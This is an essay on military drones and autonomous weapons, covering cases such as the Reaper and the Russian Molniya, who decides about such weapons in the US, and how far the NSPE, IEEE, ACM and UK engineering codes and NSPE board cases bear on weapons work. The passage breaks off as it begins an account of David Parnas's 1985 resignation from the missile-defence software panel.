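# Military drones, autonomous weapons and the limits of engineering ethics codes

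## Who decides about military drones, and what engineering codes are for

A military drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew. Armed drones carry a weapon or are themselves the weapon, like the small ones that fly into a vehicle and explode. A person, sometimes very far away, still chooses each target for most armed drones. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats at the United Nations call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

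Engineers design and test military drones and autonomous weapons, and most engineering societies have a code of ethics, a written set of standards for their members. An engineer offered weapons work, or an ethics board reviewing a contract, may reasonably consult the code about whether to go ahead. Some people argue that the codes do not answer that question, because whether to build, field and use such weapons is a moral and political matter, while the codes cover how engineers do their work. Judging that claim takes some knowledge of the weapons and of who decides about them, and more knowledge of what the codes are for.

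### From remote control to autonomy

The MQ-9 Reaper is the usual example of a remotely piloted armed drone. A crew on the ground flies it over a radio link, watches through its cameras and decides when to fire. It entered US Air Force service in 2007, and its maker, General Atomics, built 575 before closing the production line in 2025, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's top officer, told lawmakers in May 2026 that the Reaper had made "many, many strikes" in the war with Iran, more than any other platform. But it fares badly against air defences. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 45 lost in that war.

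Other drones take over from the pilot in the last seconds of an attack, mainly because jamming can break the video link the pilot needs to fly them. The operator chooses the target, and a camera and a small computer on the drone lock onto it and steer the rest of the way. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for this, the TFL-1, and released footage of its use in battle through UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. In 2025 Ukraine credited AI with guiding drones to Russian aircraft after the drones lost signal. But Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, who judged that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. By August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, both sides were using machine vision at scale, but only for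 this final stage.

The same investigation also covered a more autonomous drone, the Russian Molniya. On 6 July 2026 Molniyas struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no operator had guided them at the end. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Wreckage of Molniyas that hit the city contained Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars. According to the investigators, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a gas station, where the software selects a target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believe these to be the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in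 the loop.

The findings call for some caution because they come from officials and experts on one side of the war. Times reporters saw and photographed two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas are still strong evidence, since nobody could have steered the drone without a link. How much the machine decided is open to argument, because a person picked the gas station and the software picked the tank. The Molniya is still an autonomous weapon on the definition used here, but it does not roam a city in search of people to kill.

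Autonomy in this sense is not new either. An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon, as the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) also lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which defend against incoming fire faster than a person could follow. Another of its examples is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. The entry classifies this gun as autonomous because it both selects and engages targets, although it could be called supervised because a commander can switch it off. The entry acknowledges that the difference between the two categories is one of degree.

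The official American definition uses the same criterion, describing an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Gubrud (2015) thought this wording helpful because it avoids arguments about whether a machine has free will. However, the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that one weapon can fall under several official categories, depending on the mode its crew has chosen. Judging a real case therefore means considering the mode of use as well as the weapon itself.

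### Who decides what

Before any strike, someone has to want the weapon, fund it, specify what it must do, build it, test it and issue it to soldiers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) assigns responsibility for most of these steps for weapons with autonomous functions. The directive binds the department and the armed services.

| Decision | Who takes it in the United States |
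|---|---|
| Fund | Congress votes the money; the armed service signs the purchase contract |
| Specify | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses the military requirement; the under secretary for research and engineering oversees testable requirements and minimum thresholds for risk and reliability |
| Design | The military departments, largely through contractors such as General Atomics |
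| Test | The under secretary for research and engineering evaluates tests during development; the director of operational test and evaluation judges performance in realistic conditions |
| Start formal development of an autonomous weapon | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Field it | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, with the Vice Chairman again |
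| Authorise a strike | Commanders and operators, under the law of war and their rules of engagement |

Engineers do much of the work in the middle rows, and an engineer may well hold one of these posts, but the authority comes with the post. Nobody in the right-hand column acts on behalf of an engineering society.

The two approvals do not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which on an ordinary reading would include a drone with TFL-1-style guidance, or to supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons. Senior officials can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), which regards these exceptions as loopholes, cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The rules may also change. By July 2026, Tan (2026) was arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions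 Don’t Need an Overhaul* for an update to the definitions on which they are based.

The choice of what kind of force a country wants sits above everything in the table. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run American military operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later officials were working on it, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the timetable. Such a choice belongs to politicians, though a test report can inform it.

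The person who authorises a strike may rely on engineers more than the table indicates, because software increasingly proposes the targets. One analyst told AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran. De Roucy-Rochegonde asks what supervision would keep an operator from approving the software's recommendations without checking them. The division of labour also fits some countries better than others. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reports that officials, arms makers, coders and investors in Ukraine try out new systems together during the war. A programmer there may be much closer to the decision to use a weapon than one at a large American contractor.

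### What a profession is, and what its code does

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Engineering and ethics* (1998), the philosopher Michael Davis distinguishes three meanings of "ethics": ordinary morality, which binds everyone; the philosophical study of morality; and special standards that bind the members of a group because they are members, much as a country's law binds the people within its jurisdiction. A code of engineering ethics is ethics in the third sense. An engineer cannot escape it by saying she never promised to follow it. According to Davis, the profession's answer is that she committed herself when she claimed to be an engineer.

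Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, consider three reasons a group might want special standards on top of ordinary morality. Engineers might have copied law and medicine, which had codes and prestige, or they might have offered society restraint in exchange for status. Luegenbiehl and Davis prefer the third explanation, that a code is an agreement among the professionals themselves. They describe a profession as a group of people who cooperate to serve an ideal better than they could separately. For engineers, the ideal is roughly the efficient making and upkeep of safe and useful things. The code sets out how they will pursue it, so an engineer who refuses to cut corners on a job can expect colleagues to refuse too.

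Their example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986 Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the booster maker Morton Thiokol, backed his engineers' unanimous advice not to launch the next morning. They feared that the O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail in the cold. NASA wanted to launch. Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and he gave way. A seal failed and all seven people aboard died.

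Luegenbiehl and Davis consider what would happen if engineers had no shared rule putting safety first. Lund could still have objected, but only on the basis of personal qualms, and an employer could have treated those qualms as a defect and found someone without them. The rule gives an engineer standing to refuse *as an engineer*, which explains why people facing weapons work hope the code will help. But Luegenbiehl and Davis also grant that engineers have responsibilities beyond their profession and cannot escape blame by pointing out that the profession told them to do something.

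The duty to put the public first was a late addition to engineering codes. Formal codes appeared in England in the mid-1800s at the earliest, and in the United States only after 1900. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers voted for a code in 1906 and adopted one in March 1912, after years of revision. In 1914 the mechanical engineers adopted that code with small changes, and the civil engineers adopted their own. Under the 1912 code, engineers were to treat protecting the client's or employer's interest as their first professional obligation. Their duties to the public amounted to helping people understand engineering and discouraging false or exaggerated statements about it. Critics attacked the early codes for this almost immediately.

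In 1947 all eight major American societies adopted or assented to a common code from the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, and by 1955 some 82 organisations had accepted at least most of it. The council revised it in 1963, 1974 and 1977. The 1977 version requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", a clause that most codes now share in some form. It still includes loyalty to the employer, but further down the list.

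Two features of this history bear on weapons. First, the clause did not define "the public". Luegenbiehl and Davis could not tell from the text alone whether it included the seven astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. Second, enforcement is weak. Most American engineers hold no licence that could be revoked, and Luegenbiehl and Davis, writing around 1990, thought a member who broke a code was unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured. They compare codes to guides for conscience and public judgement. Such a code can still matter a good deal to engineers who want to do right, but it does little to restrain those who do not care.

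### The argument, step by step

The claim that engineering codes cannot settle the matter can now be stated more exactly. The version below is a reconstruction from several strands of the debate, not any one author's text.

1. A state decides whether to have and use armed drones or autonomous weapons on political and moral grounds.
2. People who agree on how such a weapon performs, and on what follows from its use, can still disagree about whether to have it.
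3. Codes of engineering ethics govern how members practise. They leave the ends of the work to clients and employers, to the law and to each person's conscience.
4. So codes of engineering ethics do not settle whether to build, field and use these weapons.

Step 1 is probably right about who holds the power, but it does not show that officials decide well or that engineers should have no say.

Step 2 needs care, because some objections do rest on facts. In 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better systems could remove. That August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, an objection that higher accuracy would not obviously answer.

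The argument depends mostly on step 3. Codes can address moral questions, and they already contain many moral rules, such as those on honesty and conflicts of interest. So the argument works only if codes don't cover what the work is *for*, which is open to doubt. The 1977 code begins with engineers using their skill "for the enhancement of human welfare", which sounds like a purpose. Whether that purpose is definite enough to rule any weapon in or out depends on the wording of the codes.

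Even if every step holds, people draw conclusions of very different strength from the argument:

- Existing codes do not settle the matter.
- No engineering code could settle it.
- Engineers, as engineers, bear no responsibility for it.

The steps support only the claim about existing codes. Extending that claim to all possible codes would require showing that something in the nature of a professional code keeps it from ruling on ends. There is some reason to doubt this. Between 1912 and 1977, American engineers moved their first loyalty from the client to the public, so the profession can presumably write other new rules. It is harder to say whether its members would agree on a rule about weapons, and whether that rule would have any authority over people who disagreed.

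The claim that engineers bear no responsibility depends on a different assumption, that an engineer's responsibilities *as an engineer* come only from the code. This is close to true by definition if "ethics" means special standards for members, but false if it means ordinary morality applied to engineering work, in which case engineers are still responsible where a code is silent. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, somebody trained the Molniya's software to recognise its targets. That person was doing engineering, and others can ask them to answer for it whether or not any code mentions weapons.

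## What existing codes say about weapons work

Step 3 of the argument is that engineering codes govern how members practise, while others decide the purpose of the work. To check this, an engineer or programmer in the United States or Britain would probably turn to one of four texts. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American society, last revised its code in July 2019. IEEE, the international society for electrical and electronics engineers, grew out of the American institute whose 1912 code put the client first. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its present code in June 2018. In Britain, the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession, and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the national academy, jointly publish the *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026).

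None of the four codes mentions weapons or war. The closest is a line in the ACM code against discrimination based on "military status". Anyone applying the codes to weapons work therefore has to rely on general clauses. It is worth checking whether a code binds the person in question before debating what a clause means, and then checking what happens to someone who breaks it.

### Whom each code binds

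The NSPE code applies to people, not companies. A note at the end explains that only "real persons" can perform professional services, and that NSPE members should endeavour to live up to the code. A drone maker's engineers can therefore break the code, but the company itself cannot. NSPE's policy statement *Ethics* (2018) only encourages licensed engineers in general to follow the code. State licensing boards adopt their own codes, which NSPE says overlap significantly with its own. A licensed engineer has reason to read the state's rules first, because the state controls the licence.

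Every IEEE member agrees to the organization's code of ethics on joining, so an electrical engineer who never joined has not agreed to it, even if they do similar work.

ACM (2018) has the broadest scope. It addresses all computing professionals, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". That covers a programmer who trains a drone to recognise vehicles, whether or not the programmer belongs to ACM, but only members can be penalised for ignoring the code.

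The UK Statement is also broad, covering technicians, apprentices, teachers and managers as well as engineers, but it ends by saying that its contents "are not rules". It takes effect through the separate institutions for civil engineers, fire engineers and other branches. According to the Engineering Council, the regulator, the Statement is meant to form the core of those institutions' codes, and registered engineers have committed to following their own institution's code. The Institution of Civil Engineers updated its code in April 2026, and ICE (2026) stresses that it applies to every member regardless of grade, role or location, so it would cover a British member building a drone base overseas.

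### What the texts require

| Code | The public | Harm and danger | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Behave "lawfully" |
| IEEE | The same duty, almost word for word | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public; avoid injuring others "by false or malicious actions" | Avoid unlawful conduct |
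| ACM | The public good is "the paramount consideration" | Avoid harm; make sure any intentional harm is ethically justified; minimise all harm | Obey rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to |
| Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering | Make others' health and safety "a leading priority" | Assess and manage risks; take precautions in proportion where harm could be serious or irreversible | Ensure work is "lawful, justified, evidence-based and in the public interest" |

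The IEEE clause on injury reads as a rule about how members treat the people around them. It covers injury "by false or malicious actions, rumors or any other verbal or physical abuses", and the clauses next to it deal with discrimination and harassment. The heading above it commits members simply "to avoid injuring others", which taken alone could cover weapons. The clause is narrower, and it would be a stretch to call a bomb a physical abuse.

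The previous British text, the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2017), required engineers to "hold paramount the health and safety of others". Since February 2026 health and safety has been "a leading priority", which allows other priorities to rank alongside it. The change may not have been meant to weaken the duty, because the new opening paragraph puts the safety and wellbeing of people and planet "at the forefront" of engineers' decisions. But the new wording gives less support to an engineer who argues that safety overrides every other consideration.

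The new Statement is the only one of the four to single out machines that act by themselves. Engineers should "consider fully the risks and ethical implications" of artificial intelligence and of technologies with autonomous or semi-autonomous capabilities. They should also anticipate misuse and avoid shifting risks onto distant places. All of this applies only "as far as is reasonably practicable", and an engineer can consider a risk fully and still go ahead. The closing paragraph supports the claim under test a good deal, stating that some "ethical issues cannot be addressed by individual engineers" and need open discussion across disciplines and society. The Statement does not list these issues, but autonomous weapons would be an obvious candidate.

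The ACM code rarely issues a flat command. *ACM Code of Ethics* (2018), an article by Don Gotterbarn and the other drafters that accompanied the last public draft, counts 76 uses of "should" and three of "must". The drafters explained that principles can conflict, and someone who *must* obey two conflicting principles breaks the code whatever they do, even when their choice is right. With "should", a professional can explain why one principle gave way to another. As a result, the code contains very few prohibitions.

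### How the societies enforce them

An IEEE investigation of a member can end in anything from an educational measure to suspension or termination of membership, according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*. It would be hard to start an investigation over weapons work. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*, the instructions for its reporting line, excludes matters that involve outside organisations, including members' employers, and issues that are potential, hypothetical or in the future. It also warns that membership alone does not give IEEE jurisdiction, and the conduct must have a clear connection to IEEE's own policies, operations or interests. If a member reported a colleague at an arms company for designing software to pick human targets, IEEE would very probably reject the complaint because it concerns work for an employer and, if the weapon is still in development, harm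 that has not yet happened.

ACM's 1992 code had a single penalty, expulsion. The 2018 revision added milder ones, and a member who notices a breach "should consider" reporting it. In Britain, Engineering Council guidance requires each institution to run a disciplinary process for breaches of its code. The Institution of Fire Engineers' sanctions, for example, range from warnings and retraining to suspension and expulsion. The British principles are explicitly not a set of rules, but they have some of the firmest enforcement behind them where an institution has turned the relevant principle into a rule of its own.

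The law also limits which rules an American engineering society can enforce. NSPE had to rescind its ban on competitive bidding after the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the ban violated antitrust law. Today NSPE influences weapons work mostly through its Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on how the code applies to particular cases. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid. In several later opinions related to military or defence work, the board gives its view of what was ethical but doesn't penalise anyone.

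### What the NSPE board decided in military cases

In Case 82-5, an engineer at a large company with defence contracts reviewed subcontractors' plans. He found problems and urged management to reject one subcontractor's work, which he thought would cost too much and cause delays. Management disagreed. After a further exchange of memos, management put a critical note in his file, placed him on three months' probation and threatened to dismiss him. He kept objecting and asked the board whether he was right to do so.

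NSPE's board thought that large defence expenditures bear on the public's "welfare", and that dismissing the case because nobody claimed the equipment was dangerous would take too narrow a view of an engineer's duties. But it concluded that the engineer had only an ethical *right* to go on protesting, as a matter of personal conscience, and no obligation to do so. The code requires an engineer to withdraw and report only when public health, safety and welfare are in danger, and whistleblowers often lose their jobs.

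Case 06-8 concerned an engineer in private practice whom the Army Reserve had mobilised as a design engineer. The army told him that military law would exempt him from civil liability for his work. He believed that his professional obligations still applied, and the board agreed. It called the right to follow one's conscience "a fundamental human right that cannot be abrogated by civil or military authority", and said that the code can help inform a person's conscience.

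The NSPE board said he could raise concerns through the chain of command but generally could not resign or report to anyone outside it, as a civilian could. It therefore concluded that military law "effectively" regulates his behaviour. It added that he should adhere to the code's provisions "consistent with" his military orders, a phrase that is hard to reconcile with the one about conscience. If an order conflicts with the code, the opinion upholds his right to his own judgement but leaves him almost no way to act on it.

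The newest case, NSPE's *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment* (Case 25-1), comes closest to the question about weapons themselves. A private firm is designing equipment to move and load live artillery shells, bombs and guided missiles. Engineer Z specifies the safety interlocks and supervises prototype tests. The project's stated aims are to reduce accidents among the technicians who handle the munitions and to make use of the munitions in combat faster and more reliable. Z thinks this over during design reviews, decides to finish the job, and emails the firm's leaders to ask for a later transfer to a team that does not work on munitions.

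The board first said that protecting people from accidents, "military or not", fits the public-welfare clause. It treated Z's deeper worry as a separate question about right and wrong in war, and described views ranging from nationalism through just war theory to pacifism without choosing among them. It repeated the line about conscience from Case 06-8, but also suggested that Z might do more good by staying. It based this suggestion on an earlier opinion about an intern who refused to design a lawn irrigation system for a resort in a dry region. The board had thought the intern could serve everyone better by proposing a less wasteful system than by refusing, but for Z's case it did not explain what the equivalent would be for a bomb loader.

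Z's question was whether it is ethical to take part in a project *knowing* that it has both aims. The formal conclusion has two answers:

- Taking part is ethical when the intent is to protect military personnel from accidents.
- Choosing not to take part in munitions design that makes lethal force more efficient and effective is also ethical, as a matter of conscience.

The board never stated in its conclusion whether taking part in the lethal side is ethical. In its discussion, it leans towards yes, observing that some engineers may choose to build weapons and others may not, and telling each to follow conscience. But in a footnote to the conclusion, it withdraws even that, saying that it "is not deciding on the ethics of war", nor on what any engineer decides about it. Separating the two aims does not help Z much either, because the same equipment serves both. Better loading and reliability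 make the weapons more effective, so Z cannot design for safety alone.

The board also found it ethical for Z to notify the firm. Z acts as a faithful agent by completing the work and is open about a conflict. If the firm cannot accommodate the request, Z will probably have to resign.

Case 25-1 is good evidence that existing codes do not settle the matter, since it comes from the people whose job is to interpret one. It is weaker evidence about the code's text, because the board itself pointed out that the code contains general moral principles it could have drawn on, including the duty to behave honourably and ethically. The board gave no reason in its opinion for staying out of the argument. It may have done so because NSPE's members disagree about war, or because it thought the question lay outside its competence.

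### Who "the public" is

The board never had to decide who belongs to "the public" in the clause requiring engineers to put the public first. In ordinary engineering the answer hardly matters, because a bridge collapse could hurt anyone and nobody intends it. But a weapon is meant to injure people, so the clause's meaning depends on who counts as the public.

If the public means the engineer's own fellow citizens, the clause can count in favour of weapons work, because a weapon that deters an invasion protects them. Case 82-5 partly reflects this view in its concern for how the country spends its defence money. If foreign civilians count as well, a drone that mistakes buses for army trucks poses the usual kind of accidental danger to the public, and an engineer who knows about the fault has a duty to report it. Enemy soldiers are the difficult group, because if they count, every weapon that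 works endangers part of the public. Then either the clause forbids all weapons, or holding the public's safety paramount allows killing some of the public to protect the rest.

The texts favour a wide reading of "the public". NSPE's preamble refers to the effect of engineering on "the quality of life for all people", and IEEE's to the quality of life "throughout the world". The UK Statement has engineers uphold the trust of society "nationally and globally". When respondents complained that phrases like "the public good" were so vague as to be meaningless, the ACM drafters replied in their 2018 article that the public is "meant to encompass all affected people". They accepted that these people may disagree about what is good in a given situation.

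The code is applied much more narrowly. The NSPE board described the problems of engineers in the defence industry as not much different from those in other industries, which suggests it did not think the code protected the people its members' bombs are meant to hit. In Case 25-1, the board discussed at some length the technicians who load the munitions, but it never considered the people the munitions might hit, whether soldiers or civilians.

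Foreign civilians seem to me the easy part of this to resolve in the texts' favour.

None of the four codes limits its protections to people in one country, and civilians abroad are as exposed to an engineer's mistakes as civilians at home. But excluding enemy soldiers from those protections requires a principle about who may be killed in war and why, and the codes contain no such principle.

### Harm that is "ethically justified"

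ACM's code goes further than the others because it openly addresses systems built to hurt people. Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", and its examples include "unjustified physical or mental injury". When harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is ethically justified and must minimise it in any case.

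During the revision, some respondents objected that a duty to avoid harm was inconsistent with work for the military or the police, where some systems exist partly to cause harm. The drafters' article reports that they changed the guidance to address this objection, with self-defence and just war in mind as cases where causing harm is not unethical. So the code deliberately makes room for weapons, and nobody can fairly read it as forbidding all of them.

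The work that Principle 1.2 of the ACM code permits depends on the words "unjust" and "justified", which the principle does not define. Two ACM members might agree that a drone will kill enemy soldiers and occasionally a civilian, but disagree about whether the war is just. Both could apply the principle carefully and reach opposite conclusions, because each must rely on a view about the war that the principle does not supply.

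The principle still places the burden of justification on the people responsible for the system, so a member cannot simply answer that justification is the client's business. Similarly, under Principle 2.6, professionals should evaluate whether an assignment is advisable as well as feasible, and their own ethical judgement is "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". Step 3 of the argument is therefore not quite right about ACM, whose code requires members to judge the purpose of the work but gives them few criteria for doing so.

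### The case that the codes already forbid some weapons

Some readers will find this too cautious and argue that if the public's welfare is paramount, the codes already rule out work that will predictably kill members of the public and need no clause about weapons. Gotterbarn took a similarly firm position when the ACM code came out. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he said that professionals should ask themselves whether to facilitate things that are bad for society, and that the code states "a thousand times" that they should not.

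The best support for this view is ACM's *Case Study* on automated weaponry, a worked example published for teaching. In it, a fictional contractor called Q Industries makes autonomous vehicles for armies and police forces. Protesters attack the vehicles, so Q adds facial recognition to spot people who may pose a threat, and then automated tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. Several governments secretly ask Q for lethal responses, from shooting known individuals to releasing small explosives, and Q agrees. Some of its engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaching confidentiality.

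The ACM analysis finds against Q because the harm is "not ethically justified" and violates Principle 1.2. It concludes that the engineers are right to speak out, but that Q's lawsuit is also justified and the engineers must accept the consequences. It condemns an autonomous weapon project under the ACM code, whereas NSPE's board was unwilling to condemn a loading machine.

But the reasons are specific to Q. The vehicles patrol protests, where facial recognition can suppress free speech and assembly, and the analysis cites human rights that the code explicitly protects. Another objection is that innocent people would suffer pain or death "without due process". Police owe people due process, but an army does not owe it to the crew of an enemy tank, so the objection would not apply to an anti-tank drone, and still less to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Much of the criticism also concerns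 the non-lethal stage of the project, including the risk that someone could swap the tear gas for a poison. The example shows that the ACM code can condemn a weapon when its use affects values the code names, but not that a weapon's autonomy is enough for the code to condemn it.

The other codes also rule out some work, mostly by requiring engineers to obey the law. An engineer bound by such a code cannot help build a weapon that is illegal in her country. The UK Statement also requires work to be "justified". A requirement to obey the law leaves lawmakers to decide which weapons are prohibited, so it does not rule out work on a weapon that is still legal.

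A better argument rests on NSPE's rule that engineers must notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that "endanger life or property". The rule refers to life without mentioning the public or nationality. Suppose an engineer warns that a drone's seeker confuses ambulances with military trucks, and a manager ships it anyway. On a plain reading, the engineer must tell the customer, even if all the ambulances are abroad. The rule does not oblige the customer to act. It also does not apply to a seeker that finds its targets perfectly, because in that case nobody has overruled an engineering judgement.

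The codes forbid some weapons work, including illegal work and work that hides a known danger. Apart from the ACM code, they do not forbid work on a lawful weapon that does what its buyer wants. Under the ACM code, whether such work is allowed depends on a judgement about justice that members must make for themselves.

### What the codes do reach in a weapons programme

The codes govern much of what engineers do within a programme that someone else has approved. All four restrict engineers to work they are competent to do, or require them to be open about their limits. In Case 98-8, which the board recalled when it decided Case 25-1, an engineer had to certify that arms storage rooms on a military base met regulations. The board considered whether the engineer was competent to do so, and did not base its decision on the work being for the Army. The same rule would stop an airframe specialist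 from signing off target-recognition software.

Under the ACM code, members should also take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess them frequently as the system evolves or not deploy it. This rule would seem to cover a weapon whose makers retrain it on new battlefield images every month, though frequent reassessment is enough to satisfy it.

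Conflicts of interest matter in an industry where people move between government and contractors. The NSPE code requires engineers to disclose anything that could appear to influence their judgement, and bars those in public service from decisions about services that they or their organisations provide. Under these rules, an official with a stake in a drone company should not help to decide whether the government selects that company's drone.

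Engineering codes apply most clearly when a weapon endangers its own side. Case 25-1 rules out the argument that soldiers fall outside NSPE's public-welfare clause just because they are soldiers. A launcher that might fire while a crew is loading it is a safety defect like any other, and an engineer whose warning about it is ignored has to take it further.

The board has also been strict about honest testing. In NSPE's *Engineers Duty to Report Government Contract Violations*, Case 09-4, a retired defence official joins a company that makes electronics for the military. He learns that for several years it has replaced a test required by its contract with a shorter and much cheaper one. He investigates, finds that the cheaper test works just as well, and advises the executives to ask the government for a contract change. They refuse, and he drops the matter. The board held that although no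 one's safety was at risk, the company seemed to be committing contract fraud. He therefore had to press the executives to seek the change and, if they still refused, report the company to the government.

The engineer in Case 82-5 could drop his objections because they were about cost and design and nobody was deceiving the customer, whereas in Case 09-4 somebody was. The code's requirement that reports contain "all relevant and pertinent information" is also meant to prevent such deception. If a seeker fails in fog, the test report has to include the fog trials, even when the contract calls only for trials in clear weather. The officials who approve a weapon have few other ways to learn about the failure.

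## How to tell an engineering dispute from a dispute about values

An engineering code can address a failure to test a weapon in fog, but not whether a war is just. Many disputes about weapons fall between the two, and members of an ethics board can argue without noticing that they disagree about different things. It helps to apply the agreed-facts test, which is to ask whether the dispute would remain if everyone agreed on how the system performs and what follows from its use. Step 2 of the argument is that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the weapon. The test lets a board check whether this is true of a particular dispute.

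### The test in four steps

1. Write down the claim in dispute as a single sentence that someone could deny.
2. List the facts each side relies on, including predictions about what will happen once the weapon is in service.
3. Suppose that both sides accept the same answers on those facts, first one way and then the other.
4. See whether they still disagree.

Suppose an engineer and her manager disagree about whether a drone is "ready". That word is too vague to test, so she writes down a more specific claim, that the army should not use the drone on roads where civilians drive. She relies on trials in which the drone mistook buses for army trucks, and he relies on new software that he thinks has fixed the fault. If both would accept the result of a new trial, their dispute is about engineering, and they should run the trial. But suppose the drone then mistakes one bus in 500 for a truck,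 and she still objects while he does not. They now disagree about how much risk an army may impose on bus passengers, which another trial can't settle.

Step 3 runs in both directions because people often do not realize that a fact did not matter to them until it goes against them.

A dispute that disappears at step 4 is factual, but it may not be an engineering dispute. For example, whether drones make governments more willing to go to war is a factual question that engineers can't answer on a test range. Historians and political scientists can study it by comparing what governments did with and without drones, though probably never very conclusively. The questions therefore fall into three groups: engineering questions, which engineers can answer with tests, analysis or accepted technical standards; other factual questions; and value questions, on which people can disagree even when they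 agree on all the facts.

One weakness of the test is that the facts may not be available in time. If nobody can find out before a weapon's first use how it will behave, someone still has to decide whether to field it. People may disagree about whether to hold it back until its makers show that it works or field it until someone shows that it doesn't. That disagreement is about values, even though better evidence would end it.

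### Six questions about one drone

| Question | Group | Who can answer it | Does a code bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the seeker pick the wrong vehicle in smoke? | Engineering | Test engineers, by running trials in smoke | Yes: members must be competent to do the work and honest about the results |
| Does the test report leave out trials that matter? | Engineering | Test engineers and the buyer's own evaluators | Yes: the NSPE code requires "all relevant and pertinent information" |
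| How many wrongly attacked vehicles are acceptable? | Value | Officials and commanders, within the law, once engineers have explained what each limit would cost | In part: engineers must disclose the danger, but no code gives a number |
| May a machine select people as targets? | Value | Legislatures, and states negotiating treaties | Slightly: ACM members must judge whether the harm is justified, with few criteria for doing so |
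| Will fielding the drone start an arms race? | Factual, but not engineering | Historians, political scientists and intelligence analysts, as a forecast | Slightly: the UK Statement asks engineers to anticipate misuse |
| Is the war just? | Value | Governments and citizens; courts on the legal part only | No: the NSPE board declined to decide it |

For the value questions, the third column lists people for their authority to decide, not their expertise. A minister has no special knowledge of how many wrecked buses are too many, but voters can remove the minister and not the engineer who writes the targeting software.

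Engineers are most likely to overreach on the arms-race question. An engineer who has spent ten years working on seekers knows a great deal about them but may know no more than a newspaper reader about how a rival government will react. She can still give her opinion, but the codes' rules on competence are a reason not to present it as an engineering finding.

The incomplete report is less simple than its row suggests, because it raises both a question of fact (whether the report omits the smoke trials) and a question of value (whether the omission is wrong). Codes can settle the value question easily because hardly any engineer disputes the answer. They have trouble with weapons because they contain few answers to value questions on which the members themselves disagree, not because they are generally unable to handle values.

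### David Parnas and the missile-defence software

In 1985 an American computer scientist tried to separate the technical question about a weapon from all the others. Two years earlier, President Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons in orbit and on the ground. Its software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits, with very little time for a person to step in.

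Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that the Pentagon office in charge had invited nine scientists to advise on the computing at $1,000 a day. One of them was David Parnas, who had helped develop the software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. He attended the first meeting, thought the problem over and resigned on 28 June 1985, enclosing short essays that gave his reasons.

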